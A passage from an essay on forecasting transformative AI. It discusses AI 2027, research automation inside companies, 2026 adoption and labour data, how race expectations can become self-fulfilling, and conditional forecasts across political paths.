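| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | no sudden leap | slow where mistakes are dangerous | decades |
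| Kapoor and colleagues (2026) | fast gains | open to reform | slower than capability |
| Farrell and Shalizi | no forecast | political struggle | political struggle |

### Research inside the company

An AI company can automate its own research without persuading hospitals, schools or the public to change anything, which is a good reply to arguments that rely on slow uptake. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo's complaint that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be better for the world if they left those until last. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes the same choice, and the public is months behind what the company has. Good's intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way while most offices were still deciding on their AI policy.

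This reply works against the claim that low public uptake proves no intelligence explosion is coming, but it works less well as a forecast of a transformed world. Customers or investors still have to pay for the research, and a superintelligence in a data centre would need factories, laboratories and legal permission before it could change how most people live. Kokotajlo himself expects society to change more slowly than AI's speed of thought would suggest, because people will still think at their usual speed.

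Research itself also contains slow steps. Suppose AI does half of a team's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The team finishes in 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the usual time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did its half instantly, the team would still be only twice as fast. The 25-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* requires that at most 4% of the original work still goes at human speed.

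Much therefore depends on the tasks AI does worst. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with a checkable answer and those on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers on their own, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, since people there still choose the questions. But the rejections suggest that the last few per cent could take longer than the trend in the first 50% implies, though sceptics have said this about many earlier obstacles that AI then overcame.

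### The record in 2026

People who doubted that AI would soon become capable have been wrong on most points. Carrico's comparison to a pile of abacuses has held up poorly. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. The *AI 2027* team did better than most of its critics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), co-author Scott Alexander credits the scenario with predicting that AI agents would quickly take over programming in early 2026.

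Individuals have also taken up AI quickly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Businesses are paying for it too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. A strong version of the normal-technology view, in which organisations hardly use AI for years, does not fit these numbers.

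The effects on the economy as a whole are much harder to find. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but part of that growth came from investment in AI itself. A new data centre adds to output while it is being built, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it.

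The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and heavy hiring just after the pandemic could explain some of it, and the decline began when AI could do far less office work than it can now.

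Capability rose about sixteenfold on one demanding test while growth in output per hour did not visibly change. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this, and it resembles the early decades of factory electrification. But the data cover only a year or two, and national statistics tend to miss changes that start in a few firms. We can't tell from these figures whether the delay will be five years or thirty. They also aren't evidence against an intelligence explosion inside a company, which might not affect national output per hour until late.

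In some trades, permission to use AI comes slowly. Kapoor and colleagues mention opposition to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They regard both as mistakes. Whether or not they are right, a forecaster needs to judge only whether the restrictions will last.

### How talk of a race can start one

A forecast of a race can change how the people in it behave. The sociology of expectations explains how belief in progress can sustain investment, and belief in a rival can work in a similar way. Suppose two companies each choose whether to hold back or race, with these invented payoffs:

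- 10 to each if both hold back
- 8 to a company that races while the other holds back, and 0 to the other
- 4 to each if both race

If a company thinks its rival will race with probability p, it expects 10 × (1 − p) from holding back and 8 × (1 − p) + 4p from racing. Holding back is better if p is below one third. At p = 0.2, the company expects 8 from holding back and 7.2 from racing, so it holds back. If a widely read forecast then raises p to 0.5, it expects 5 from holding back and 6 from racing, so it races. Its rival makes the same calculation and also races, so the forecast comes true, although both companies would have preferred that neither race.

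The result depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each company would race whatever it believed, so no forecast could make a difference and only a rule binding both companies would.

AI leaders' statements fit the first set of payoffs better. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that many executives and researchers believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) say that the companies want a neutral body to verify that all of them are slowing. But executives have an incentive to sound reluctant, and a company that valued winning above everything would say much the same in public.

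During the Cold War, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The American build-up continued anyway, reaching 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in turn. The American armed forces and their suppliers wanted the missiles regardless, but the false belief made the programme much easier to justify.

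Expecting a race also changes the plans of people who fear one. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, distinguishes working for a global pause from preparing for a world where that pause never happens. In the second case, he wants the companies most concerned about safety to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead to make AI safe at the last moment. This may be sensible if the race will happen anyway, but rivals who see a company extending its lead cannot easily tell this plan from an attempt to win, and may speed up in response.

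*AI 2027* may itself have made a race more likely or less likely, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance, and they could have taken it as a warning about racing or about China. Its authors have since used the attention to argue for a slowdown, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. If they succeed, their forecast will have helped to prevent what it predicted.

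### A forecast with politics in it

A conditional forecast gives a prediction for each of several political outcomes, along with the probability of each outcome. For example, a forecast up to a fixed date might cover three paths. On the race path, governments encourage developers to go as fast as they can. On the mixed path, some countries restrict AI and others do not. On the slowdown path, the main countries agree to limit AI. The numbers below are invented.

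| Path | Capability | Permission | Uptake | Chance of transformation | Probability of path, forecaster A | Probability of path, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Slowdown | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the three steps on each row gives the chance of transformation on that path. Forecaster A's total is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.44, and Forecaster B's is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.31.

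A and B agree about everything technical but disagree about whether governments will reach an agreement. If they published only 44% and 31%, readers would probably assume that B was more sceptical of AI, and the two might argue about benchmarks without finding out why they differ.

Two forecasters can also give the same overall probability while disagreeing widely about how much politics matters. Suppose forecaster C thinks politics makes no difference and gives a 44% chance of transformation on every path. A's overall forecast today is also 44%. If the United States and China signed a treaty that put the world firmly on the slowdown path, A's forecast would drop to 10%, while C's would stay at 44%.

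Separating the steps also matters, because politics affects them by different amounts. On A's numbers, the chance that somebody builds the necessary AI is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, much higher than the 0.44 for a transformation. B's political assumptions lower the chance of capability to 0.65, a drop of about an eighth, but lower the chance of transformation by nearly a third. The capability figures are more relevant to someone worried about an intelligence explosion inside a company, and the transformation figures to someone planning for mass unemployment.

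Averaging dates across political outcomes raises a similar problem. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence comes around 2030 without an agreement and around 2040 with one. A forecaster who thought the two outcomes equally likely might give the average, 2035, although superintelligence arrives then in neither case. A government that prepared for 2035 would be about five years late without an agreement and about five years early with one.

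A conditional forecast is also easier to judge afterwards. If a forecaster gives only a year and it passes without a transformation, they can blame politics even if critics blame the technology. With the table, we can compare the forecast for the path the world took with what happened. One outcome can't settle whether 0.6 was the right number, but many such forecasts about different technologies could.

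One weakness of the method is that its paths depend partly on the technology. A frightening advance could push governments towards an agreement, while a Chinese breakthrough could push the United States towards a race. Publishing the probabilities might also change them, as the two companies showed. Another weakness is that the slowdown path may only postpone the risk. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement collapsed after several years, developers could race again with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, so a 10% chance by the original date might be followed by a much higher chance soon afterwards. Forecasters can address this by giving probabilities for several dates and stating how likely the agreement is to last.
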